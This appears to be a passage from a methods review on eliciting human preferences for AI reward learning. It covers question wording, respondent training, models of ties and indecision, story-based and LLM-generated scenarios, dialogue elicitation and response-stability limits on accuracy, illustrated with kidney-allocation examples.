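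The simplest method changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups read either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

The table shows the share of answers that agreed with each model when the researchers applied it with the true rewards and no random error. In each cell, the first number is for the control group and the second is for the group the researchers tried to influence.

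| Method | People per group | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39–43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing only the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

In the new game, a spaceship flies to Earth past asteroids, and the rewards are different. Training on partial return carried over to it, but training on regret did not. People trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a scale where 7 is very difficult). They also rated themselves lower at calculating their measure (4.6 against 6.0 out of 7). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think learning a difficult calculation and then a second game tired people out. That may be right, but there was also little room for improvement,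 because untrained people already agreed with the regret model in 73% of their answers, only slightly less often than people trained on regret did in the original game.

To test whether better-behaved answers produce better rewards, the researchers fitted reward functions to random subsets of the answers and had a simulated driver maximise each one. A reward function passed if the driver achieved over 90% of the possible improvement over random driving. Influencing people generally raised the pass rate. It did so even for the regret question and for regret training in the new game, where the answers had hardly changed. This is a little odd and could be chance, since each group had only nine or ten people.

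Training on partial return in the original game lowered the pass rate, probably because of the pairs people judged. If both paths have three moves, adding 2 points to every move raises both totals by 6 and leaves the difference unchanged. The learner then can't distinguish a loss of 1 point per move from a gain of 1 point per move, and a van that gains from every move has no reason to finish its delivery. The learner can distinguish them using pairs in which one path reaches the destination early. When the researchers added 50 such pairs with computer-generated answers, the pass rate rose for every group. Training people to follow a model can't make up for scenarios that don't determine the model's weights.

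The samples are a weak point. In the question experiment, the researchers removed 33 of 60 people for failing checks of understanding or attention, so the results describe the people who understood the game best. The researchers also counted answers rather than people in their significance tests. The effect of the partial-return question had a p-value of 0.016, but 450 answers from nine people are much weaker evidence about a wording than 450 answers from 450 people would be.

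The effect of a question's wording is also hard to predict. In another version of the game, tunnels sent the van to a random place. The researchers asked 10 people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would consider both the points earned and where the van ended up. Their answers did not move significantly towards a model based on those two things, but did move significantly towards the regret model, which in this version ignores good and bad luck.

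Developers who ask people to compare single chatbot replies can mostly ignore the choice between partial return and regret, because the two models hardly differ when there is only one step. The choice will matter more as developers collect comparisons of long conversations or of agents working through a task.

### Whether training creates the preferences it measures

If researchers teach people how to answer a survey, the answers may reflect the teaching rather than the people's own values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they do not change a person's underlying reward function, only how the person uses it to answer. For example, someone who wants quick deliveries can judge a path by its points or by the quality of the driving without changing that goal.

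This is hard to dispute in the delivery game, but only because the researchers set the rewards. Every group learned what coins and sheep were worth before comparing any paths. The researchers also considered whether the training had merely taught people those values better. If it had, the same group's answers should have fitted both models best. But in the original game, the group influenced towards each model gave the answers that fitted it best.

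A values survey has no official list of rewards, so nobody can check that the rewards stayed fixed. Some evidence also suggests that people will follow a rule they only partly accept. After the training experiment in the original game, participants rated how often they had agreed with the rule they learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for the regret rule and 4.2 for the partial return rule, yet both groups followed their rule about three quarters of the time. In a kidney survey, respondents taught that the better choice is always the patient with more life-years to gain might give very consistent answers that are weak evidence of what they value.

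It seems reasonable to tell people whether to judge a decision or its result, but not how much each feature should count. A designer could test whether training changes only how people answer by training half the respondents to judge decisions and half to judge results, then fitting each half with the matching model. If it does, the two sets of weights should be about the same.

### Undecided respondents

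All the methods so far assume that people have an answer to give. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues let participants choose "can't tell", but discarded those answers. Training made such answers rarer. In the original game, the control group chose "can't tell" in 27 of 500 cases, compared with 9 for the group trained on regret and 3 for the group trained on partial return.

Many surveys don't offer such an option. This would do little harm if undecided people chose at random, because each would then add half a vote to each side on average. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of young dependants. Sixty people had to choose a patient, while 62 others could also choose to flip a coin.

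| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Coin flip allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People flipped the coin 30% of the time when they could. Dropping those answers gives the more popular patient 89% of the remaining votes, and splitting them equally gives 77%. People who had to choose gave that patient 83%, and McElfresh and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that either way of treating the coin flips reproduces this result (p < 0.01). If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the people who would have flipped a coin chose the more popular patient when they had to decide.

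People can be undecided for different reasons, and McElfresh and colleagues wrote a model for each. Each answer has a score, and the probability of giving that answer is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. The coin flip has a fixed score $\lambda$. If people flip because the patients seem too similar, the score for choosing A is A's total minus the other patient's. If they flip because the features conflict, the score for choosing A is only A's advantage on the feature where A does worst.

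These reasons lead to opposite predictions. In the original kidney question, patient A is 2.0 ahead on life-years and 1.2 behind on waiting. If $\lambda$ is 0, a respondent bothered by similarity flips the coin 27% of the time, and one bothered by conflict flips it 70% of the time. Doubling both gaps lowers the first figure to 16% and raises the second to 90%. A designer could include a few pairs like this to find out why people are undecided, which matters because most models of ties assume the options are close.

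### How a tie enters the model

The simplest method counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Knox and colleagues' formula for fitting a reward allows for this, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes an earlier chatbot ranking that did the same. A tie then adds

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log P(\text{A over B}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log P(\text{B over A})$$

to the error that the learner tries to minimise. This is smallest when both options have the same score, so every tie pulls the two scores together.

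Two models from 1967 and 1970 give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper's model has a threshold $\alpha$, and an option wins only if its lead, including random error, exceeds it:

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-\alpha)}}, \qquad P(\text{B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,d+\alpha}}.$$

The remaining probability goes to the tie. Davidson's model sets the three chances in the proportions

$$P(\text{A}) : P(\text{tie}) : P(\text{B}) \;=\; e^{d/2} : \nu : e^{-d/2},$$

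where a larger $\nu$ means more ties. Both models make ties more common when the scores are close. The difference is that Davidson's keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. As *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) explains, allowing ties therefore doesn't distort how the two options compare.

This affects a learner that ignores ties. Suppose the respondent reports a tie 21% of the time on the kidney question, where the true score difference is 0.8.

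| How the respondent produces ties | Picks A | Picks B | Difference fitted after dropping ties | Difference fitted after splitting ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Kupper's model ($\alpha$ = 0.5) | 57% | 21% | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Davidson's model ($\nu$ = 0.58) | 54% | 24% | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Dropping ties doesn't bias the estimated difference between two options under Davidson's model, but exaggerates it under Rao and Kupper's. Splitting ties shrinks the estimate under both. A designer who records ties can fit both models and see which predicts new answers better. A model with a threshold can also predict a tie when two scores are close but not equal, which the weighted sum in the heart-transplant study could not do.

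Researchers have started to use these models to train chatbots. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts both models to a common training method. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modelling ties, but had no human-labelled data that included them, so its results don't show how real annotators would use a tie option.

### Forced answers and reported indecision

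In their simulated adaptive surveys, Flanigan and Si separate two kinds of indecision by adding up the evidence for each option. *Indifference* means there is little evidence for either, and *conflict* means there is plenty for both. In the kidney question, the evidence is 2.0 for patient A and 1.2 for patient B. The difference is a quarter of the total, so someone who needs a difference of at least 40% of the total to choose is in conflict. If both gaps were a tenth as large, the total would be only 0.32, and the same person might be indifferent.

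The simulated respondents weighed five features, and the learner assumed that everyone followed the Bradley-Terry model. When undecided, however, respondents flipped a coin, went by their most important feature that clearly favoured one option, or chose the candidate most like themselves.

| What undecided people did | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
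| Went by one important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Each loss measures how far the learned rule's choice fell short of the best one, as a share of the gap between the best and worst available. The average losses were small, but the learned weights were clearly wrong, with errors of 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. In 38 of 40 simulations, people who decided by one feature made it look more important than it was. Such errors might be acceptable in a survey meant only to produce good typical decisions, but not in one meant to explain what people value or to handle unusual patients safely.

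Flanigan and Si then let respondents report that they were undecided, and the learner needed far fewer questions. With moderate indecision, the total error in the weights (maximum 2) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and was 0.014 after 100. After 100 questions, the error was 0.16 when people had to choose and did so exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and 0.34 when the learner dropped the undecided answers. Forced choice did better only when indecision was extremely common.

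Reports of indecision help because they set both an upper and a lower limit on the weights. Ignoring random error, if someone chooses patient A in the kidney question, a year of waiting counts for less than 2.5 life-years. If they report conflict instead, and need a 40% difference to decide, a year of waiting must count for between 1.1 and 5.8 life-years, which rules out caring almost entirely about one feature. Asking people whether they were indifferent or in conflict barely changed the speed of learning, so a single "can't decide" button may be enough for fitting weights. The distinction could still be useful afterwards, since a hospital has more freedom where people are indifferent than where they are torn.

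The size of the gain probably won't carry over to real surveys. In the simulation, people report indifference exactly when the total evidence is below the threshold, which makes each report unusually informative. Flanigan and Si also warn that real people may press the button to avoid thinking, and that the gain may be smaller when the learner doesn't choose the questions. But real people do experience indecision. When Flanigan and Si reread Keswani and colleagues' 20 interviews about kidney patients, they found signs of it in 18, such as going back and forth or describing the choice as difficult.

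### Indecision in people and in language models

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, but the models seem to show little indecision even when they have a way to express it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) gave language models the same kinds of kidney questions that people had answered in earlier studies. In 14 forced choices, people went against the majority 17% of the time. The models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time, even though each answered the whole set 60 times.

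When Dickerson and colleagues added a coin flip as an answer, people chose it on all kinds of questions, but the models hardly ever did. Replacing it with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made some difference for a few models, but the models still rarely declined to choose between the patients. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

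The researchers then trained four smaller models on decisions by 132 people, using 30 answers from each person for training and 10 more for testing. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% correct on forced choices, and from 45% to 66% when people could also choose a coin flip. Predicting one of three answers is harder than predicting one of two, so the lower scores don't show that the coin flip made the data worse.

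Before training, none of these models flipped the coin. Afterwards they often did, but over 60% of their coin flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. One likely reason is that the models were given information about the two patients but not about the person answering. If people are undecided about different cases, a model trained on everyone's answers together can learn how often people are undecided without learning when a particular person will be.

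### Strength of preference and more than two options

A survey can also ask how strongly someone prefers an option. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that Rao and Kupper's model is an ordered logit, a standard model for answers on a scale. The model therefore extends naturally to strength of preference. Adding a second threshold at 2.0 separates slight preferences from strong ones. For the kidney question, the chances are then 23% for "strongly A", 34% for "slightly A", 21% for a tie, 16% for "slightly B" and 6% for "strongly B". If A led by 3.0 instead of 0.8, "strongly A" would rise from 23% to 73%, while A's share in a forced choice would rise only from 69% to 95%. But people may differ in what they call a strong preference, so the learner has to estimate thresholds for each person, which uses up some of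 the extra information.

People sometimes prefer an action that the survey doesn't offer. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two and four options in 307 moral dilemmas, about half from film plots and half from situations that an AI system might face. The four-option version added a compromise, which kept something from each side, and a "reframed" alternative, which changed the terms of the conflict, for instance by considering someone the original options had ignored. Five people judged each dilemma in each version, with separate groups for the two versions and only 31 participants in total.

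People chose one of the two added options about 61% of the time, only somewhat more than the 50% expected from choosing at random among four options. The compromise was clearly popular, at 35% to 38%, but the reframed alternative got about 25%, which is no better than chance.

The added options also changed which values people's choices seemed to express. A language model labelled each option with the values it represented. In the dilemmas for AI systems, the share of chosen values labelled as freedom rose by 4.5 percentage points with four options, and the share labelled as justice fell by 3.9. These shifts are small and depend on the labels, but they suggest that some people who seem to put justice above freedom in a forced choice may just be rejecting the only other option.

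The usual model for several options gives each one a chance of being chosen proportional to $e$ raised to its score. It implies that a new option takes votes from the others in proportion to their popularity. But a compromise that closely resembles one side will probably take more votes from that side. A designer should therefore also ask some people to choose between only the original two options, and check that their relative popularity stays the same.

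The wording of the question also affects how often language models choose a compromise. Choi and colleagues first asked the models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict, and then tried other instructions. GPT-4o chose an added option in 41% of dilemmas when the instructions mentioned only ethics, and in 59% when they emphasised resolving the conflict. The researchers didn't repeat this test with people.

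## Scenarios written as stories

Choi and colleagues used moral dilemmas written as short prose rather than as tables of features. Many AI researchers write scenarios this way, and some questions, such as whether to report a friend's tax fraud, don't fit easily into a table. Stories are also easier to picture than lists of numbers, and they can include circumstances that a table would leave out. Brauner adds that a table may lead people to judge each row separately, when in real life they would react to the whole situation.

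But the details of a story tend to vary together, so a learner can't tell which of them affected the respondent's answer. Prose can also make the answers worse. In *The Impact of Presentation Format on Conjoint Designs*, Cassel, Magnusson and Lundmark (2022) gave some people a paragraph of text and others a table with the same information. When people judged one description at a time, those with tables answered more consistently and ignored fewer features. When they compared two descriptions, tables produced much better data on every measure except the number of features ignored. This makes sense, because someone comparing two paragraphs has to find a feature, such as waiting time, in each before weighing it. *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments* found no difference between text and tables in 7,895 ratings. But the raters were 408 university students, who are used to reading dense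 paragraphs, and they rated descriptions one at a time.

### The two patients as a story

Here is the original kidney question in prose. The words in bold add something that the table didn't contain.

> **Maya** is a **young teacher** who has waited three years for a kidney. With a transplant, she would probably live another 20 years, **long enough to see her two daughters grow up**. **Mr Harris** has been on the waiting list for seven years. A transplant would give him about 10 more years.

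| Unintended cue | What it may add |
|---|---|
| "Maya" and "Mr Harris" | Each patient's sex, a guess at ethnicity, and a friendlier tone for one of them |
| "Young" | Age, which some people count separately from life-years |
| "Teacher" | Usefulness to society, while Mr Harris has no job |
| "To see her two daughters grow up" | Two dependants, and an image of what the extra years are for |

Maya also gets 32 words and Mr Harris only 20. Suppose the respondent from the kidney example, who gives 0.5 to each dependant, ignores everything in bold except the daughters. The daughters raise Maya's lead from 0.8 to 1.8, so the respondent picks her 86% of the time instead of 69%.

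A single story like this would do little harm in a long survey, but writers choose details that go together. Patients with many years to gain are usually young, and young patients in stories often have small children. If every 10 extra life-years come with two extra dependants, a learner given only the life-years and waiting times will fit a weight of 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 per life-year, which is 50% too high. This is the omitted-feature problem again, except that respondents can now read the missing feature instead of having to guess it.

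### Templates and small edits

The simplest remedy is a template with slots, such as "Patient A has waited [3] years for a kidney and would live about [20] years longer with a transplant." The researcher fills the slots from an ordinary experimental design and keeps all the other words the same. The result is close to a table written out as sentences, so it loses much of what made the story vivid.

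A language model can write a livelier scenario from the same slots. In Brauner's survey platform, the researcher writes a general instruction, the software adds the levels for each option, and a model turns them into a scenario of three to five sentences. The researcher can also give the model hints that respondents don't see. For the level "high screen brightness", a hint might explain that the screen is bright enough for direct sunlight. Such hints make the text more concrete but can introduce extra cues. If a hint for "20 life-years" mentions young patients, the model may make the patients young in every story with that level.

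The platform saves every prompt and text, so researchers can at least search for such patterns afterwards. They can also vary the writing style as a separate feature to see how much the wording matters. Brauner's trial of the platform, with 55 people, used generated images, so it doesn't show how well the generated stories work.

A *minimal edit* changes one detail of a vivid story. Suppose half the respondents read the story above, and the other half read a version in which Mr Harris has waited three years instead of seven. If they all have the same weights as our respondent, 86% of the first group and 95% of the second pick Maya. These percentages correspond to score differences of 1.8 and 3.0. Dividing the gap of 1.2 by the four-year difference in waiting time gives the true weight of 0.3 per year waited. The learner doesn't need to know how much the daughters or the teaching job count,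 because they affect both groups equally and cancel out.

Each edit shows the effect of one detail in one story, so the designer needs several stories to find out whether the effect is general. Some details are also hard to change alone. For example, if the edit makes Maya 70, her daughters are no longer children and 20 more years is no longer believable.

### Scenarios that each target one trait

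Experts can also write each story around a single consideration. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, describe 62 scenarios about medical triage, which means deciding whom to treat first. Cognitive scientists wrote them to measure six traits of the person deciding:

| Trait | What someone high in it does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people | 21 |
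| Moral desert | Favours patients who behaved well, such as someone hurt while helping others | 12 |
| Continuing care | Keeps treating current patients rather than switching to new ones | 12 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers a predictable result, even if it is somewhat worse on average | 8 |
| Fairness | Treats people the same whatever their group, status or past actions | 6 |
| Protocol focus | Follows the rules even when an exception would save time or effort | 3 |

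A typical scenario has about 120 words of background and 23 words of answer options. The author labelled each answer as high or low on the trait, and at least one other researcher checked the labels. Most scenarios test one trait, although some answers have labels for several.

This makes each answer easy to interpret, but it doesn't reveal trade-offs. Someone may choose the fair answer in all six fairness scenarios and the utilitarian answer in all 21 others, and the designer still won't know how many lives this person would give up for equal treatment. Finding out requires scenarios in which the two traits conflict. The labels also record what experts think a choice means. Hu and colleagues used the scenarios to steer language models, so their results don't show whether lay people choose the "fair" answer because it is fair. With only three scenarios about following protocol, a designer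 could easily mistake a cue that happened to appear in all three for the trait.

### From Weights to Words

Instead of controlling the text in advance, researchers can let the stories vary freely and work out their features later. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, did this with 300 actions from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas. They first turned each action into an *embedding*, a list of 4,096 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A weighted sum of these numbers could predict choices, but nobody can estimate 4,096 weights from the 20 answers that each respondent gave. They therefore reduced the list to ten features with names, in five steps:

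1. They drew 100 pairs of actions from three bands of similarity, measured by the distance between embeddings, so that some pairs were close and others very different.
2. For each pair, a language model wrote five reasons why someone might choose one action and five for the other.
3. The model merged the reasons into about 50 themes and then into named dimensions, each with a low and a high end. The researchers kept the ten along which the actions varied most.
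4. For each dimension, the model compared pairs of actions and judged which had more of the quality. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped inconsistent verdicts. A Bradley-Terry model turned the rest into a score for each action.
5. A regression found the combination of embedding numbers that best predicted these scores. The software could then calculate an action's level on each dimension from its text.

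The ten dimensions were moral integrity, social harmony, informality, tradition, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and structure. None of them is directly about hurting or helping someone, which is surprising for moral dilemmas, perhaps because step 3 favours qualities that differ a lot between actions over qualities that people care about.

The ten dimensions are nearly uncorrelated across random pairs of actions. On average, correlation with the other nine raises the variance of a weight by only about 14%. But the ten together capture just 15% of the variation between the embeddings, so omitted features remain a problem.

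Wojtowicz and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 450 people judged dilemmas, and in the other, 449 people chose between films, for which the researchers had found ten other dimensions. After five practice questions, each person made 20 choices from a mix of similar and contrasting pairs. The question for the dilemmas was "Which action is more ethical or understandable?" The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first group only made choices. The other two also saw three sentences after each choice, such as "You prioritize privacy", about the dimensions on which the two options differed most. The second group could affirm or remove each sentence, and the third could change its strength on a five-step scale, which ran from "downplay" to "prioritize" for the dilemmas.

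This feedback addresses the main weakness of stories. Someone who chose the more private action because it kept a promise can remove the sentence about privacy, so the learner can infer that privacy probably wasn't the reason. But respondents could only edit the model's sentences, so the study doesn't show whether feedback in their own words would help.

The learner chose the weights $w$ that minimise

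$$-\sum_t \log P(\text{answer}_t \mid w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w-\bar w\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry fit, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls them towards $\bar w$, the average of the person's feedback on each dimension, with strength $\mu$. The table shows the change in held-out accuracy, in percentage points.

| Condition | Comparison | Dilemmas | Films |
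|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Named dimensions against ten random combinations of the embedding | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Affirm or remove | Named dimensions with feedback against the same without | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Five-step scale | Named dimensions with feedback against the same without | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the −0.7. Random combinations are easy to beat, so the more impressive result is that the named dimensions also predicted at least as well as the ten combinations that capture the most variation. Using named dimensions therefore lets people read the weights without reducing accuracy. Feedback helped most after only a few choices, and helped less as the number of choices grew.

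The gains from feedback are less certain because they depend on values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ that the researchers tuned afterwards on other participants. With the values used during the survey, feedback added 1.8 and 1.1 points for dilemmas and 0.1 and 0.5 for films, and only the 1.8-point gain was significant. An affirmed sentence partly repeats the choice it came from, so a fair test has to hold out the feedback on a question along with the answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe $\bar w$ as an average over all the questions in which a dimension appeared. If that average included the held-out question, it would inflate the gains, though the lack of any gain from affirming sentences about films suggests the effect is small.

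In both experiments, people who had given feedback preferred the profile of their preferences that used their feedback, and rated its predictions as more accurate. The preference for this profile was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas. But these profiles used the original values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$, with which feedback hardly improved the predictions for films. People may have preferred the profiles because they recognised their own edits, so their endorsement is weak evidence that a value model is accurate.

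### Scenarios written by language models

A language model can write more dilemmas in a day than a team of experts could in years, but many of them may be near copies. To prevent this, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of over 3,000 values and had three different models write requests to a chatbot that put the two values in conflict. Using three models helped because each tended towards different topics and a different style. The models also rewrote each request twice, once with the user leaning towards each value. After removing refusals and unfinished texts, the researchers had over 410,000 scenarios.

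They then used embeddings to check how diverse the scenarios were. In a subset of 300,000, even the most similar requests drew different behaviour from chatbots, and at least 150,000 differed in topic or in the opinion the user expressed. They picked smaller sets with an algorithm that looked for scenarios as far apart as possible and favoured those on which 12 chatbots disagreed.

These methods suit their original purpose of finding gaps in the written rules that developers give to chatbots. They work less well for a survey of human values, where a request that leans towards one value would be a leading question. Removing similar texts is also risky, because two versions of Maya's story that differ only in a waiting time have almost the same embedding. The algorithm would probably delete one of them, and with it the comparison that isolates how much weight respondents give to waiting. Diverse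 topics don't guarantee that the features vary independently, so the designer has to check this separately.

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) used more controlled scenarios. GPT-4.1 wrote stories in which a government limits a right. The stories varied by which of 24 rights was limited, whether the restriction was minor or severe, and whether there was civil unrest, a natural disaster or no emergency. Each of the 144 combinations had one story. Averaging over the 24 rights can smooth out incidental differences between stories. But a comparison between two particular stories mixes the intended difference with any others the model introduced, and separating them would require several stories per combination.

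To check the texts, Samway and colleagues tested whether a language model could identify the restricted right and the severity. This helps show whether the intended features are present, but not whether lay people notice them. The only people who answered the scenarios were four annotators, who judged 20 of them.

A high realism score from a language model would be no better evidence that respondents understand a story. A conversation between two surgeons can be realistic and still mean nothing to most respondents. Long sentences and medical terms that a model processes easily may also confuse respondents or make them lose interest halfway through. If the model that rates a story was trained on much the same text as the model that wrote it, it may rate the writer's clichés as realistic. Only testing the wording on people revealed the problem with "three-monthly" in the survey about contraceptives.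 A designer can test stories the same way by asking a few respondents to retell each one, state the levels of the intended features, and say what else they assumed about the characters. Language models are more useful for listing every difference between two stories, because they are less likely than a tired researcher to overlook that only one patient has a job.

### Letting respondents supply the considerations

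Researchers or models choose what a scenario is about in all these methods, but an interview lets respondents choose. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) calls this approach Moral Graph Elicitation. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and politics, about how an AI system should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

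People often began with slogans, so the chatbot asked what they paid attention to when making such choices, or for an example from their own lives. It then summarised their answers on a "values card", which they could edit. One card about abortion advice might list ways to help the girl make her own choice, and another might list people with more life experience who could guide her. Almost all participants (97%) ended up with a card.

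Participants then read stories written by GPT-4 about someone who moved from one card's value to another's, and said whether that person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two cards. The final "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

The graph contains considerations that a designer might never have put in a table, but it has no weights. An arrow shows that most people think one value is wiser than another in some context, not how much of one they would give up for the other. The arrows may also depend on the storytelling. The researchers told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. A designer could test this by writing a second story for each pair,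 in which the person switches between the values in the opposite direction. If both stories won a majority, the arrow would be weak evidence about which value people think is wiser.

Dialogue can also serve as direct input to a reward model. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), 21 people watched a simulated farm worker pick apples and explained whether it was behaving respectfully. A language model guessed which features each person was using, suggested others, and asked whether they mattered. It later asked about the cases that were hardest for it to judge. Another language model then used the whole conversation to predict the person's judgments. A second study, with nine people, used Moral Machine dilemmas.

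| Method | Farm worker | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with first explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Language model with the full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |

The figures for the farm worker are balanced accuracy, which weights both answers equally even when one is more common. Participants mentioned 12 features of respectful behaviour, such as staying in one's own orchard or picking up garbage before taking apples, and only one pair of participants used the same set. Here the dialogue was more accurate than the neural network, which had to learn the relevant features from positions on a grid. In the Moral Machine, the network received a prepared list of 26 numbers describing the characters and circumstances, and was much more accurate than the dialogue. Conversation therefore seems most useful when nobody knows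 the relevant features in advance.

Blair and colleagues credit reflection for the gain over the first explanations, but the dialogue may also have changed participants' views. Participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, and several said the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The first explanations would then predict the later labels badly, even if they had accurately described what people thought at the time.

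A designer who wants weights can use interviews to find the features and then estimate the weights from controlled comparisons. Interviewing one group and surveying another is safer, because a chatbot's suggestions can then influence which features appear in the survey but not how its respondents weigh them.

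## Testing the learned model on repeated, unseen and real choices

Fitting a model always produces a set of weights, even for someone who clicked at random. Repeating some of the scenarios is an easy way to check whether the weights describe lasting preferences. *Response stability*, which is how often a respondent gives the same answer to a repeated scenario, limits how accurate a model of that person can be.

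### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose a respondent gives their usual answer to a question with probability $s$ each time, regardless of what they answered before. Two of their answers differ if the first is the usual one and the second isn't, or the other way round:

$$P(\text{two answers differ}) = s(1-s) + (1-s)s = 2s(1-s).$$

If a respondent gives their usual answer with probability $s$ = 0.89, they disagree with themselves on about 20% of repeats (2 × 0.89 × 0.11). A model that knows only the facts about the two patients cannot tell these repeats apart, so the best it can do is always predict the usual answer, which is right 89% of the time. Predicting the other answer on some repeats lowers its expected accuracy. For example, a model that imitated the respondent by predicting the usual answer on a random 89% of repeats would be right only about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²).

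In practice, a designer observes the share of repeats that differ, $D$, and works backwards:

$$s = \frac{1+\sqrt{1-2D}}{2}.$$

The formula works for one question at a time. Applying it to an average over many questions makes the ceiling look too high. If someone always gives the same answer to half of the questions and gives their usual answer to the other half 70% of the time, the true ceiling is 85%. But their answers differ on 21% of repeats overall, and putting that average into the formula gives 88%.

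A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which repeated human judgments agree, because both judgments are noisy. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models that judge computer-generated music. When annotators judged its 500 test pairs again, they agreed with the original labels about 75% of the time. The best reward model scored 74% on how well the music followed the instructions and 78% on musical quality. But if two equally noisy judgments agree 75% of the time, each matches the usual answer about 85% of the time. A model that always gave the usual answer would then score about 85%, so reward models may still have room to improve.

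The ceiling on accuracy also depends on how close the choices are. For the original kidney question, even a model with exactly the right weights would reach only 69%. A figure like the 75.8% in the heart-transplant survey is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often people would repeat their own answers.

### Kidney scenarios repeated over two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues ran the first stability studies with kidney questions. They repeated six scenarios in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in the other. In the larger study, people gave their usual answer over 99% of the time when nearly everyone chose the same patient, and 86% to 88% of the time when opinion was divided. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer. People took longer over answers that differed from their usual one, so haste doesn't seem to be the reason for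 the changes. Changes were most common when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

They also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of all possible pairs, not much more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. Some disagreement is inevitable with only 60 answers per session, so the researchers repeated the analysis with simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule. Two models of the same simulated respondent agreed on 88.6% of pairs. Boerstler and colleagues take the difference between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that real people change how they decide from one session to the next. However, the simulated respondents made no random errors, so a real person with constant weights and ordinary random error would also fall below 88.6%. A fairer comparison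 would give the simulated respondents as much random error as real people showed on the repeated questions.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with many more people. They recruited 1,410 participants for up to five sessions and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were about two days apart. Eight features described each patient: child dependants, life-years gained, years waited, past violent crimes, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, obesity, expected working hours after the transplant, and the chance of rejection.

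Six scenarios appeared twice in every session. The researchers designed them with three grades of conflict between the features.

| Conflict | Features favouring each patient | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | One against seven | Patient A would gain 5 more life-years, but patient B does better on everything else |
| Medium | Two against two, with four equal | A has no past crimes and didn't drink. B has three dependants and is less obese |
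| High | Four against four | A has waited 2 years longer, could work more hours, has no past crimes and isn't underweight. B has 2 more dependants, would gain 5 more life-years, drank less and has a slightly lower chance of rejection |

On average, 6% to 20% of people's answers to a scenario differed from their usual answer. This share, $1 - s$, was lowest when conflict was low. If everyone were equally stable, two answers to the same scenario would differ 11% to 32% of the time, and the ceilings would range from 94% down to 80%.

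The true ceilings are probably a little lower, because a few repeats can make a person look more stable than they are. In six tosses of a fair coin, for example, the more common side comes up 66% of the time on average, rather than 50%. On the other hand, the researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' sides each time to stop people from recognising the scenarios, so some changed answers may be reactions to the new layout.

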